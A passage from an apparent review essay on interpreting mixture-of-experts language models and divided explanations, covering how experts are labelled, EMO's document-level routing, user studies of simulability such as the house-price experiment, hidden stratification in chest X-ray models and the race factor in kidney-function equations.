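In layer 30, the expert with the highest router weight had 23% of the total weight on average, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. Counting how often each expert is selected would therefore make the experts look more alike than they are.

Zhuo and colleagues then assigned a feature to an expert if the expert supplied at least a fifth of the contributions to that feature, on average, over a large body of text. They used GPT-5.5, a language model, to describe up to 2,000 of these features per expert and to judge whether each description fitted a theme.

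| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Expert 50 comes close to matching a context, because programmers have a name for Java, can recognise it and expect different rules for it than for web pages. It can also exist alongside the standing committee in the same model. If the committee members have high weights on every subject, they will make up most of a list of the top experts by domain. And if code goes to a Java expert, a web expert and several others, none of them may stand out for a domain as broad as computing.

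The four experts in the table were chosen as examples, and other experts are harder to name. GPT-5.5 labelled expert 72 "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". A reader who sees that expert 72 is active can't tell which half of the label applies without reading the text.

### How many contexts one expert covers

Lasy and colleagues argue that experts like this are typical. Text contains far more fine-grained subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Similar subjects often occur together and could interfere with each other inside one expert, so there is less confusion when an expert handles unrelated subjects, such as algorithms and exercise, which rarely occur together.

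To test this, they found the 20 features for each expert that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into.

| | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues' prediction for an expert with one topic | 1 |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
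| Random features | 16.6 |

The experts' features are closer to a random spread than to a single cluster. But expecting each expert to fall in one cluster is too strict, because 50 clusters can split a subject that people would count as one. A medical expert could easily have features in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and surgery. The comparison with random features is more informative, and it suggests that experts have some common themes without being limited to one.

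Lasy and colleagues also wrote descriptions that combine an expert's features. A language model used these descriptions to predict when each expert in gpt-oss-20b would be active. It scored 0.49 with them and 0.30 with descriptions based on the tokens the expert receives. This resembles a simulability test with a language model in place of a person. The combined descriptions predict better, but a list of unrelated subjects is not a context that people already recognise.

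Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, favour narrower descriptions. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert changed the hidden state most, and asked it for a one-sentence label. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and a third responds to Iranian administrative geography. A second language model then used each label to distinguish passages in which the expert was active from passages in which other experts were. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most labels.

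The choice of passages may explain part of the difference from Lasy and colleagues' findings. An expert could have its largest effect on LaTeX brackets and a smaller effect on many other subjects. Its label would then accurately describe where the effect is largest but omit the other subjects.

Herbst and colleagues also measured how specialised experts are by dividing the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. In late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad topics. However, the measure itself should produce some increase, because an expert that promotes words about bees and never words about wasps looks more specialised once a cluster of insect words is split to separate the two.

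The expert may be the wrong basic unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the most important neurons, the small units inside each expert, for different domains and found that their order of importance within an expert varied between domains. The same expert can therefore serve two domains with different neurons, and a single name for the expert would hide that difference.

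### Testing the names by removing experts

A label can predict when an expert is active without describing what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues checked whether the labels of 30 experts in OLMoE described what they do by writing 20 sentences for each. For an expert on idioms, for example, a sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", and the expert should help the model predict "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word.

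They also report that in 80% of cases, the router didn't select the expert for sentences written for other experts. That is roughly what chance would give, because OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts for each token, so a randomly chosen expert would not be selected 87.5% of the time. The result for the matching sentences is the stronger evidence, because a randomly chosen expert would be selected only about 12.5% of the time.

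This experiment measures how much an expert pushes the output towards a word. Switching experts off would show what the model loses without them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tried this in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, keeping the 12 of 32 experts that were most active on a single handwritten paragraph. Removing the other 20 from the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10% across four topics. The error rose substantially when the texts also included answers, so testing only prompts would have made the removed experts seem redundant.

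### Topics from document boundaries

Some researchers try to produce clearer experts by changing the training, for example by giving each expert a narrower vocabulary. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports a vocabulary spread of 0.330 for its router, compared with 0.366 for a standard one, where lower means more specialised. A narrow vocabulary makes an expert easier to describe but doesn't connect it to a kind of situation, since an expert that handled only commas would also score very well.

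Whether experts specialise by topic seems to depend on how much text is routed at once. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), experts tend to specialise by topic when the router selects them once per text, and by finer distinctions when it selects them for each token.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, combine the two. Their model still routes every token separately, but all the tokens in a document must choose from the same pool of experts:

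1. The router calculates its usual probabilities for every token in the document.
2. The program averages them and keeps the d experts with the highest averages.
3. Each token selects its eight experts from this pool.

The size of the pool, d, varies at random from document to document, so that the trained model works with subsets of different sizes. The method needs no document labels and relies only on a document usually staying on one subject. Ordinary load balancing would undermine this by spreading each document over all the experts, so the program balances their use over many documents at once.

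Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard mixture-of-experts model of the same size on one trillion tokens. They say that EMO performs as well as the standard model, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests.

| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
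| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The benefit appears when most experts are gone. For each subject, such as physics, the researchers used a few example questions to find the most relevant experts and deleted the others. With a quarter of its experts left, EMO lost about one percentage point, while the standard mixture lost about 10. With an eighth left, the losses were about three and 15 points. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so a loss of 10 points removes more than half of the standard mixture's advantage over guessing. Randomly chosen subsets soon fell to the level of guessing as they shrank, confirming that the choice of experts mattered.

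The groups also became easier to name. When Wang, Bhagia and Min clustered tokens by their routing, the standard mixture's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's had ones such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". A language model wrote these descriptions, so they need the same check as the names a specialist gives to clusters.

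If a model can still answer physics questions with only its physics experts, those experts are enough for physics, but the rest of the model may also be able to do physics because other experts may have learned much the same material. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a company could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in products for children. Before relying on this, the company would have to remove those experts and check that the model lost the unwanted ability and kept its others.

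### Assigning domains to experts

Other designers choose the domains before training, which determines what each expert learns from. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe two such methods, BTX and FlexOlmo, which divide the training data into domains such as maths and code, train separate experts on them and merge the experts into one model. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that labels for a large collection of text are ambiguous and hard to obtain, and that fixed domains limit overall performance. However, their main comparisons are with standard mixtures and undivided models, so these don't show how much the labels reduce performance.

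*Self-MoE* (2024) describes a model with experts for four domains, including knowledge, reasoning and coding. On average over tokens and layers, its router sent coding tasks mainly to the coding expert and knowledge tasks mainly to the knowledge expert, though it sometimes combined experts from different domains. These averages show that the router chooses experts in line with their names. Showing that the coding expert is responsible for the model's coding ability would require removing it and comparing the loss on coding with the loss on other tasks.

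People can also supply domain labels without assigning a domain to any particular expert. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) averages the router's probabilities over all the texts with the same label, and adds a term to training that rewards differences between the averages for different labels.

An example with four experts and equal amounts of maths and law shows what this adds to load balancing.

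| Routing | Maths: share per expert | Law: share per expert | Overall share per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% each |
| Separate | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 25% each |

The load-balancing penalty is the same for both because it depends only on the overall shares. The new term favours separate routing, so a person's belief that maths and law are different contexts can change how the model divides its parameters.

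The term would also reward separating texts by unhelpful labels. If someone labelled texts by British or American spelling, the router could learn to send the two groups to different experts, even though both require the same knowledge of biology.

Languages are among the easiest contexts to label, but it isn't always clear whether an expert belongs to one. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) counts an expert as exclusive to a language if that language accounts for more than a set share of the expert's use. An expert whose use is 60% French would count as a French expert at a threshold of 50% but as a shared one at 70%.

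### Labelled domains and discovered clusters

If the domains that people recognise are the right way to divide a language model, they should either resemble the divisions that models learn by themselves or produce better models than those divisions do.

EMO's use of experts somewhat resembles the way people divide text into domains, although it was trained without the domain labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min ran 20 million documents from 24 human-labelled domains through EMO and a standard mixture of experts, then compared the average use of experts in each domain. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the standard mixture. In EMO, the scores were generally below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related domains were more alike than unrelated ones.

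Zhuo and colleagues found a looser match in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had no such training. They asked GPT-5.5 to group the labels of all 128 experts in layer 30, and it produced 11 groups. Computing had 28 experts and mathematics and reasoning had 20, but art appeared in only one expert's label, together with animals. Another 36 experts belonged to groups that are not subjects, such as punctuation and document structure. A person who assigned one expert to each school subject would have given art a larger share of the layer than it has in the trained model, and would have left out punctuation.

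Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the proportions may follow the training data, which probably contained a lot of code and maths. They couldn't check this because Qwen's developers haven't published the data mixture. If they are right, the division reflects what the developers collected as well as the structure of the subjects.

Clusters can also approximate human labels outside language. In *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026), a program divided a mixture of two image collections into 30 clusters and assigned the clusters to two experts. One expert received 17 clusters, all from the first collection, and the other received the remaining two from that collection and all 11 from the second. The match was weaker for time series from four domains, where an average of 86% of the examples in a cluster came from the same domain.

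That paper uses routing by the true domain labels as an upper limit on what any router could achieve. This assumes that the human division is the best one. But a time series of electricity use that rises and falls every day might have more in common with a road traffic series that does the same than with another electricity series that doesn't.

A division of text can also be judged by its usefulness, which is separate from its resemblance to human labels. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) tested this by splitting a collection of text into k-means clusters and training a separate language model on each. Dividing the text always gave better predictions than training one model on everything, and the best number of clusters increased with the computing budget. This suggests that no single list of domains is correct, since a division that suits a small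 budget may be too coarse for a larger one.

EMO's training method would allow a direct comparison between human labels and other ways of grouping experts. A researcher could train the model three times, assigning a pool of experts to each document, to each human-labelled domain, or to each discovered cluster, with as many clusters as domains. Testing all three versions with most of their experts removed would show whether the human labels had produced more useful groups. Removing one group at a time would then show whether the abilities lost match the group's name.

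## Tests of whether people understand divided models

Most of the evidence so far comes from measurements a program can make without anybody reading the tree, such as counting its tests or comparing its predictions with a network's. But the case for contexts is a claim about people, and only a few studies have shown explanations of divided models to people.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
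|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How often the explanation and the model agree | Whether anyone can use the explanation |
| Size, such as APL | How many steps a reader has to carry out | Whether readers carry them out correctly |
| Predicting the output | Whether a person can work out what the model does in a given case | Whether the person knows what would change the output |
| Predicting a change | Whether a person knows how the output responds to one input | Whether the person can work out the output itself |
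| Ratings | Whether people find an explanation useful or convincing | Whether they have understood it correctly |
| Review by a specialist | Whether the explanation fits what is known about the domain | Whether it fits the model |

To measure simulability, a researcher asks a person to predict the model's output for a case, then checks the prediction against the actual output. Only the two prediction tasks allow this.

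It matters that researchers check the answers against the model. The study of MUSE checked them against the explanation, and readers got 94.5% right. Suppose an explanation of a yes-or-no model has fidelity F, and readers follow it correctly in a share r of cases. If the two kinds of error are independent, the readers predict the model correctly in this share of cases:

F × r + (1 − F) × (1 − r)

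The last term is for cases where a reader misreads a wrong rule and so gets the right answer. If F is 80%, roughly what MUSE achieved on a deep network, and r is 94.5%, the result is about 77%.

People can do well on a prediction task without learning anything from the explanation. A doctor, for example, may predict a medical network's outputs well just by knowing medicine. To find out what the explanation added, a researcher has to know how well the same people, or similar ones, predict without it.

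### What the physicians confirmed

Wu and colleagues relied on specialists' opinions. Besides the intensive-care specialist who recognised his own categories of patient in the regional trees, they consulted a sepsis specialist about the earlier global trees. He approved of the tree for ventilation, which used the amount of oxygen the patient was given, the breathing rate, and the levels of carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood. He said these all measure how well someone is breathing. The trees helped him work out what the models might be doing, and so whether he would trust them.

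Wu and colleagues themselves compared a tree for HIV with published research. The tree predicts which patients will struggle to keep taking their medication, mainly from the amount of virus at the start and the number of earlier treatments. This fits studies in which patients who start with more virus get ill faster and need several combinations of drugs, which makes the treatment harder to keep to.

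A review like this can catch a rule that makes no medical sense before a hospital uses the model. But a specialist who sees only the tree can't tell whether an odd rule comes from the network or from the tree's imperfect copy of it. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Fidelity for that outcome was 81%, the lowest of the five sepsis outcomes. If that figure applies to the tree the specialist read, the tree and the network disagreed about nearly one patient in five, and those young patients may have been among them.

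A sensible tree can misrepresent the network in the same way. Nobody asked the physicians to predict the network's output from a patient's record.

### Teachers' ratings of named groups

Swamy and colleagues recruited 56 teachers to rate explanations from four models that predict whether a student will pass an online course. Two were versions of InterpretCC, one using named groups of features and the other selecting single features. The others were SENN, which forms its own concepts from the data, and NAM, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

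The teachers saw the predictions for four students, three of whom had failed the course. They weren't told whether the predictions were right. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the criteria by importance, which gave the weights in the table.

| Criterion (weight) | Named groups | Single features | SENN | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (0.28) | 3.53 | 3.88 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
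| Trustworthiness (0.23) | 3.36 | 3.78 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Actionability (0.21) | 3.37 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Completeness (0.16) | 3.10 | 3.67 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Conciseness (0.12) | 3.72 | 3.68 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Overall | 3.41 | 3.78 | 3.38 | 3.20 |

Swamy and colleagues conclude that people prefer InterpretCC, but their results mainly support this for the version without groups. That version scored statistically significantly higher than SENN and NAM on every criterion except completeness. The version with named groups came first only for conciseness, by 0.04 points, and last for completeness. Overall, it scored about the same as SENN, whose concepts have no names.

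The published examples suggest why. For one student, the single-feature version plotted the time between attempts at a quiz and the total time spent on problems over four weeks. The grouped version plotted a single score for one group, "proactivity". A teacher can advise a student to spend longer on the problems, but advice to "be more proactive" is vague.

The plotted score may also have been misleading. The researchers calculated it by averaging the features in the group, which include the number of videos a student watches ahead of schedule and the average delay before watching a lecture. A proactive student has a high value for the first and a low value for the second, so the two would partly cancel out unless the researchers reversed the delay before averaging. This doesn't affect the expert inside the model, which receives the separate features, but the teachers saw only the average.

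Some of the differences between the models' ratings probably come from the charts. The SENN explanation showed 180 values for each of five concepts, which would explain its low score for conciseness. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they had to heavily process the SENN and NAM explanations and that the presentation may have influenced the ratings.

The study also has limited bearing on contexts, because InterpretCC groups features rather than students. The study had no prediction task, so a teacher could give an explanation five points for usefulness while misunderstanding it completely.

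### Predicting the direction of a change

Ismail and colleagues used a prediction task to test IME, their mixture of simple experts. Fifteen participants looked at shops from the Rossmann sales data and answered questions such as how the predicted sales would change if the number of customers rose to 800. They could choose an increase, a decrease or no change.

For each shop, participants saw two explanations. One listed the weights of the linear expert that IME had selected. The other came from SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, and explained an ordinary neural network trained on the same task. Across 77 samples, participants were right 69% of the time with the IME weights and 42% of the time with SHAP.

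With three options, guessing would get 33% right on average. The percentages correspond to 53 and 32 correct answers out of 77. Someone who guessed every time would get at least 32 right about 8% of the time, so the SHAP scores may not have helped at all.

The instructions put SHAP at a disadvantage. Under the instructions, a positive value meant that sales go up as the feature goes up, and a negative value meant the reverse. This is true of the weights in a linear equation, but a SHAP score measures how much a feature's present value moves the prediction away from an average. In the published example, the number of customers has a weight of 1.18 on the IME screen and a score of −0.82 on the SHAP screen. A shop with fewer customers than usual could easily get a negative score because that lowers the forecast. More customers would then raise the forecast, but a participant who followed the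 instructions would answer "decrease".

The two explanations also described different models. The network explained with SHAP may have been harder to predict with any explanation. Applying SHAP to IME would have removed this difference.

Participants only had to read the sign of one linear weight, which should have been easy, so 69% is not especially high. Some weights appeared as 0.00, which leaves it unclear whether the answer is "no change". Changing the input could also have made the gate switch to a different expert, which participants couldn't foresee because the screen didn't show the gate. The model had 20 experts, but participants didn't have to find the right one or remember more than one, so the result shows how well people read a linear equation and little about whether they understand a model divided into 20 parts.

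Ismail and colleagues also asked participants which explanation they trusted more. Participants chose IME for 87% of samples and SHAP for 6.5%. Such answers prove little, because law students trusted a biased bail model when its explanation left out race.

### House prices in two parts

The most informative study compares divided and undivided explanations of the same model. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) explains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The model predicted house prices in King County in the United States from each house's number of bathrooms, living area, building-quality grade and age.

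All the explanations were linear formulas. Each feature had a weight, such as $25,000 per bathroom, and a fixed amount called the adjustment completed the sum. The study compared four ways of supplying these formulas:

- Global: one formula for every house
- Separate: one formula for each of two subspaces, with no connection between them
- Incremental: one basic formula, plus a list of changes for the smaller subspace
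- Local: a new formula from LIME for each house

A program formed the subspaces by trying every possible cut-off on every feature, fitting a linear formula to the model's predictions on each side, and keeping the split with the smallest total error. That split was at a living area of 2,500 square feet. The program labelled the group with more houses typical and the other group outliers.

For the incremental version, the training objective also discourages changes:

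cost = sum of (formula's estimate − model's prediction)² + λ × sum of the absolute changes to the weights

This pushes unimportant changes to zero, so the reader doesn't have to learn them. The result for house prices was:

| Part of the formula | All houses | Change for 2,500 square feet or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each bathroom | $25,000 | None |
| Each 1,000 square feet | $95,000 | +$120,000 |
| Each step in grade | $140,000 | None |
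| Each year of age | $3,100 | +$760 |
| Adjustment | −$917,000 | −$371,000 |

For example, the living area of a 2,800-square-foot house contributes 2.8 × ($95,000 + $120,000), or about $602,000. The incremental version contains eight numbers, compared with ten for two separate formulas and five for a single global one.

The border came from the data, but it is close to a context that people recognise. "Large house" is a familiar idea, and a reader can sort a house with one comparison. In interviews with 14 students before the main experiment, several expected different rules for different houses. One said it was "not very realistic" for the factors to be the same for every type. Another was right that the value of extra space changes when a house is already large, but expected it to fall. In the model, extra space adds more than twice as much value in a large house as in a smaller one.

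Dividing the houses made the explanations more faithful. Bo and colleagues found the same for a model of heart disease, split at age 58, and a model of cars' fuel economy, split by engine power. The table shows the average difference between each explanation's estimate and the model's prediction.

| Model | Global | Separate | Incremental | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | $68,400 | $48,500 | $53,800 | $32,400 |
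| Heart disease risk (percentage points) | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | 1.91 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.53 |

Two separate formulas cut the error by 29% for houses, 15% for heart disease and 43% for cars. The penalty on changes made these reductions slightly smaller.

### What participants predicted and remembered

In the main experiment, 160 people recruited online each worked with one kind of explanation. That is about 40 per kind if the groups were equal. Each person went through 30 houses, drawn from a set in which half were large. For each house, the participant:

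1. saw only its features, and estimated both the explanation's output and the model's price
2. saw the explanation, and estimated the model's price again
3. saw the model's actual price

After the last house, participants filled in the weights from memory. Half of them took more than 96 minutes over the whole study.

Bo and colleagues report most results by comparing groups of explanations:

| Measure | Better result | Worse result |
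|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the model, explanation hidden | Separate, incremental and local: $172,600 | Global: $270,100 |
| Error in predicting the model, explanation visible | Separate, incremental and local: $66,000 | Global: $145,100 |
| Error in predicting the explanation's estimate | Separate and incremental: $134,200 | Global and local: $231,600 |
| Time per prediction, explanation hidden | Global and incremental: 46.8 seconds | Separate and local: 55.7 seconds |

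The first row is the best test of what people had learned, because they couldn't copy anything from the screen. The global group's average error was $97,500 higher than the other groups'. Bo and colleagues describe this as 16.5% lower error for the other groups, but they divided the difference by the average house price of $589,800. The reduction is 36% relative to the global group's own error.

Dividing the houses worked better than explaining them one by one only for large houses. For these, the average error of people who had learned from separate or incremental formulas was $104,600 lower than that of people who had learned from local formulas. The paper also gives $104,600 as the average error of the better groups, which must be a misprint if the difference is correct. The local group's average error was $292,800, so the better groups' average would have been about $188,200.

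These errors are still large. Even the better groups in the first row were off by 29% of the average house price, after practising on a model with four features and at most two formulas. They had learned something about the model, but few people would say they could simulate it.

Participants could see the explanation, so they could have copied its estimate. If the test houses were typical of the data, copying the global formula would have given an average error of about $81,000. The global group's error was $145,100, so its members would have done much better by copying. For the other three groups, copying would have given an average error of about $54,000, not far below the $66,000 they achieved. Results on this test therefore depend heavily on how accurate the explanation is and how much people rely on it.

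The global formula was not the easiest to remember, though Bo and colleagues had expected it to be because it has the fewest numbers. People who had learned it were as bad as the local group at predicting the explanation's own estimate. Recall of most of the weights did not differ significantly between any of the groups, but the incremental group recalled the adjustment more accurately than the global and local groups, by $456,000. Its advantage over the group with separate formulas was small and not significant.

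The adjustment is the hardest part of the formula to interpret. It would be the price of a new house with no bathrooms, no floor area and a grade of zero. Remembering it helps someone calculate a price, but not understand what buyers pay for. The recall test is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the predictions are.

Dividing the model slowed people down when the two formulas were unrelated. People with separate or local formulas took 19% longer than those with global or incremental ones. Stating the second formula as a set of changes seems to have removed this delay without making the predictions worse. One student in the interviews still found the additions time-consuming.

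Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the four kinds of explanation. On a scale from −3 to +3, they found the explanations slightly helpful (0.84) and predicting without them fairly difficult (−0.75). The global group made errors more than 50% larger than the other groups did, but rated its explanation about as highly. This is a reason to be cautious about the teachers' ratings of InterpretCC, which could not be checked against predictions.

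### What the house-price study leaves open

Every participant saw the model's actual price after each house, so people could learn from the prices alone. The study had no group that practised without an explanation, so the divided explanations may have helped, or the global one may have misled people who would have done better without one. This matters because Bo and colleagues note that many studies, such as one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, have failed to find that explanations measurably improve understanding.

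The screening also hides some of the difficulty of using a divided model. To enter the study, people with separate or incremental formulas had to show that they could tell which formula applied to each of four houses. Of the 496 people who took the screening questions, 336 failed, and the published results cover only the third who passed. If the longer questions for divided explanations excluded more people, those groups may also have been more able to begin with.

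Bo and colleagues had predicted that in the first row of the table, the local group would do worse than the other three, which would be about equal. In the other rows, they expected all four groups to differ. For the comparisons in the table, they instead combined groups with similar results and compared them with the rest. This makes it hard to tell how large the difference is between any two kinds of explanation, and it can make differences look more certain than they are.

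The study also did not vary who chose the border, since every divided explanation used the same learned one. It therefore supports the claim that two simple formulas can teach people more than one formula can, but it provides no evidence that the division has to match a context that people already recognised.

### How the burden grows with more regions

Bo and colleagues tested only two subspaces and expect that more would add complexity. The table shows how quickly complexity would grow if their example had more subspaces, assuming five numbers per formula, three changes for each additional subspace in the incremental version, and 30 practice houses.

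| Regions | Numbers in separate formulas | Numbers in incremental formulas | Practice houses per region | Pairs of regions to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 17 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 62 | 1.5 | 190 |

Incremental formulas slow the growth in how many numbers a person has to learn, but don't stop it. With 20 regions, as in the IME study, a person would have to learn 62 numbers and would practise on each region once or twice.

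How much of a divided model a reader needs depends on their job. A nurse on the surgical ward needs only one tree, but a doctor who moves between wards has to pick the right one each time. This takes no effort if the regions are wards, but finding one of 20 regions through yes-or-no questions takes at least four or five questions. Many of the regional trees in Wu and colleagues' experiments took about as many questions to follow, so finding the region first would roughly double the work.

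An inspector checking whether the model treats similar patients alike has the hardest job, because they must compare regions with each other. Five regions give 10 pairs to compare, and 20 regions give 190. Participants in existing user studies were closest to the nurse's position, because they saw one case at a time, usually with the relevant part of the explanation already on the screen.

### The missing experiment

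None of these studies compares regions that people can name with regions that they can't. An experiment that did so could use a single trained network that predicts ventilation for patients in five care units. Keeping the network fixed ensures that everyone tries to predict the same outputs. Each group of participants would get a different explanation:

| Group | Regions | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | Care units | Their usual names |
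| B | Care units | Letters |
| C | Regions that an algorithm finds | Letters |
| D | Ranges of record numbers | Letters |
| E | None: one tree for all patients | None |
| F | No explanation | None |

Comparing neighbouring rows would separate the possible causes of any benefit. If people do better with A than with B, the familiar names help, since the trees are identical. If they do better with B than with C, the specialists' borders are better than the algorithm's. A gap between C and D would show the value of grouping similar cases, and a gap between D and E would show the effect of dividing the model at all. F would show how well people do from general knowledge.

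The regions in groups A to D should match in number and size. This is easy in D, which uses record numbers. If the cardiac unit has 12% of the patients, its counterpart in D can be everyone whose record number ends in 00 to 11. Readers can also sort patients by record number, so D would not fail just because they couldn't find the right tree. The algorithm in C would need a limit on the size of its regions.

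All the trees should have the same maximum depth, except the single tree in E, which should get a few extra tests to make up for the work of finding a region. Fidelity would then differ between groups, so the researchers should report it separately. If readers followed their trees correctly 95% of the time, they would predict the network correctly in 86% of cases with a fidelity of 90%, and in about 73% with a fidelity of 75%. A 13-point gap could appear even if people found both sets of trees equally easy to read.

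In half the trials, the screen would show which region the patient is in, and in the other half the participant would have to work it out. Comparing time and accuracy between the two halves would show how much harder the task is when people must identify the region themselves, which the screening in the house-price study concealed. Each region should have equal numbers of yes and no predictions, so that giving the same answer every time scores 50%.

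Some questions should cover more than one context. For example, a participant might see a surgical patient and be asked what the network would predict if the same patient were in the medical unit. People can apparently know the rule for each context without noticing that the rules conflict, as with the firefighters who expected identical fires to spread differently.

The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% correct at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 900 answers. That is 45 people answering about 20 patients each, and more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Researchers should also run the study once with doctors and once with people who have no medical training. If the names of the units help only the doctors, the benefit comes from what they already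 know about those patients, and the same names would not help a patient understand the prediction.

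## Where human-defined contexts fail

A region with a familiar name is easier to use, but it may still be poorly chosen. For example, a hospital's usual categories may miss the division that most affects a model's behaviour, or they may introduce a mistaken belief about patients into the model.

### The division that nobody listed

The argument for contexts assumes that the situations people name match the places where a model's behaviour changes. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a counterexample in chest X-rays. They examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 images to recognise 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a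 tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain.

| Pneumothorax images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The network seems to have learned partly to recognise the treatment, a chest drain. It did worst on untreated patients, whose lives depend most on the diagnosis, yet its overall AUC closely matched earlier published results. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if the image showed a drain and 60% of the time if not. The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent, because the overall figure would be about 0.91 if all three used the same images of patients without a pneumothorax, but this discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the last two rows.

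Any radiologist would recognise "patient with a chest drain" as a context, but the dataset's labels didn't include it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised groups of cases that can affect a model's performance. Dividing the patients by age or ward would probably have left patients with and without drains mixed together in every group.

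Specialists can sometimes find such groups by listing them in advance, as a radiologist did for a network that detects hip fractures. The radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The network found 98.1% of all the fractures, but only 91.1% of those labelled "cervical" and 90.0% of those labelled "subtle". These percentages imply that about seven of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

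A list like this can include only what its author thinks of. The researchers instead discovered the problem with chest drains when a radiologist looked through the images that the network had wrongly classified as healthy and noticed that many had no drain.

### Race in the kidney equation

Choosing a context means assuming something about the domain, and the assumption may be wrong. For example, measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate the rate from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation from 2009 that became standard in the United States also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

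*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) describes how developers justified adjusting estimates of kidney function for race. Black people had higher average creatinine levels than white people, which some researchers attributed to greater muscle mass, though later analyses cast doubt on this explanation. The adjustment raises Black patients' estimates, making their kidneys appear healthier, so it could delay their referral to a specialist or entry on the transplant list.

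Collecting more data would not have corrected this belief. A large dataset can correct for a division that predicts nothing, such as one by record number, but the difference in average creatinine was real. The explanation for that difference was doubtful, and measuring the equation's accuracy could not test it.

The data don't determine which groups to use. Vyas and colleagues discuss a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, and gives lower estimates for African American and Hispanic women. In the study behind it, marital status and insurance type also correlated with success, but the developers left them out.

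In 2021, researchers published a new kidney equation without race. The table shows the results of three versions of the equation for an invented 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.3 milligrams per decilitre. Doctors usually treat an estimate of kidney function that stays below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease. The errors are medians from a comparison of estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 people.

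| Equation | Estimate if he is Black | Estimate if he is not | Error for Black people | Error for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 68 | 59 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race factor deleted | 59 | 59 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 63 | 63 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race factor without refitting the equation nearly doubled the typical error for Black people. Refitting the whole equation brought the error back to its original size but in the opposite direction, so the main risk became overtreatment instead of delay. Refitting also made the estimates for everyone else less accurate.

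According to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, the new equation lowered the estimated number of American adults with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. The estimate rose for Black adults but fell by more for other adults.

A better solution is to measure something that makes the context unnecessary. The kidneys also filter cystatin C from the blood, and its level depends much less on race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, found that equations using both creatinine and cystatin C had an average error of 1.8 for both Black and non-Black participants. The figure for Black participants is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.1 to 2.6.

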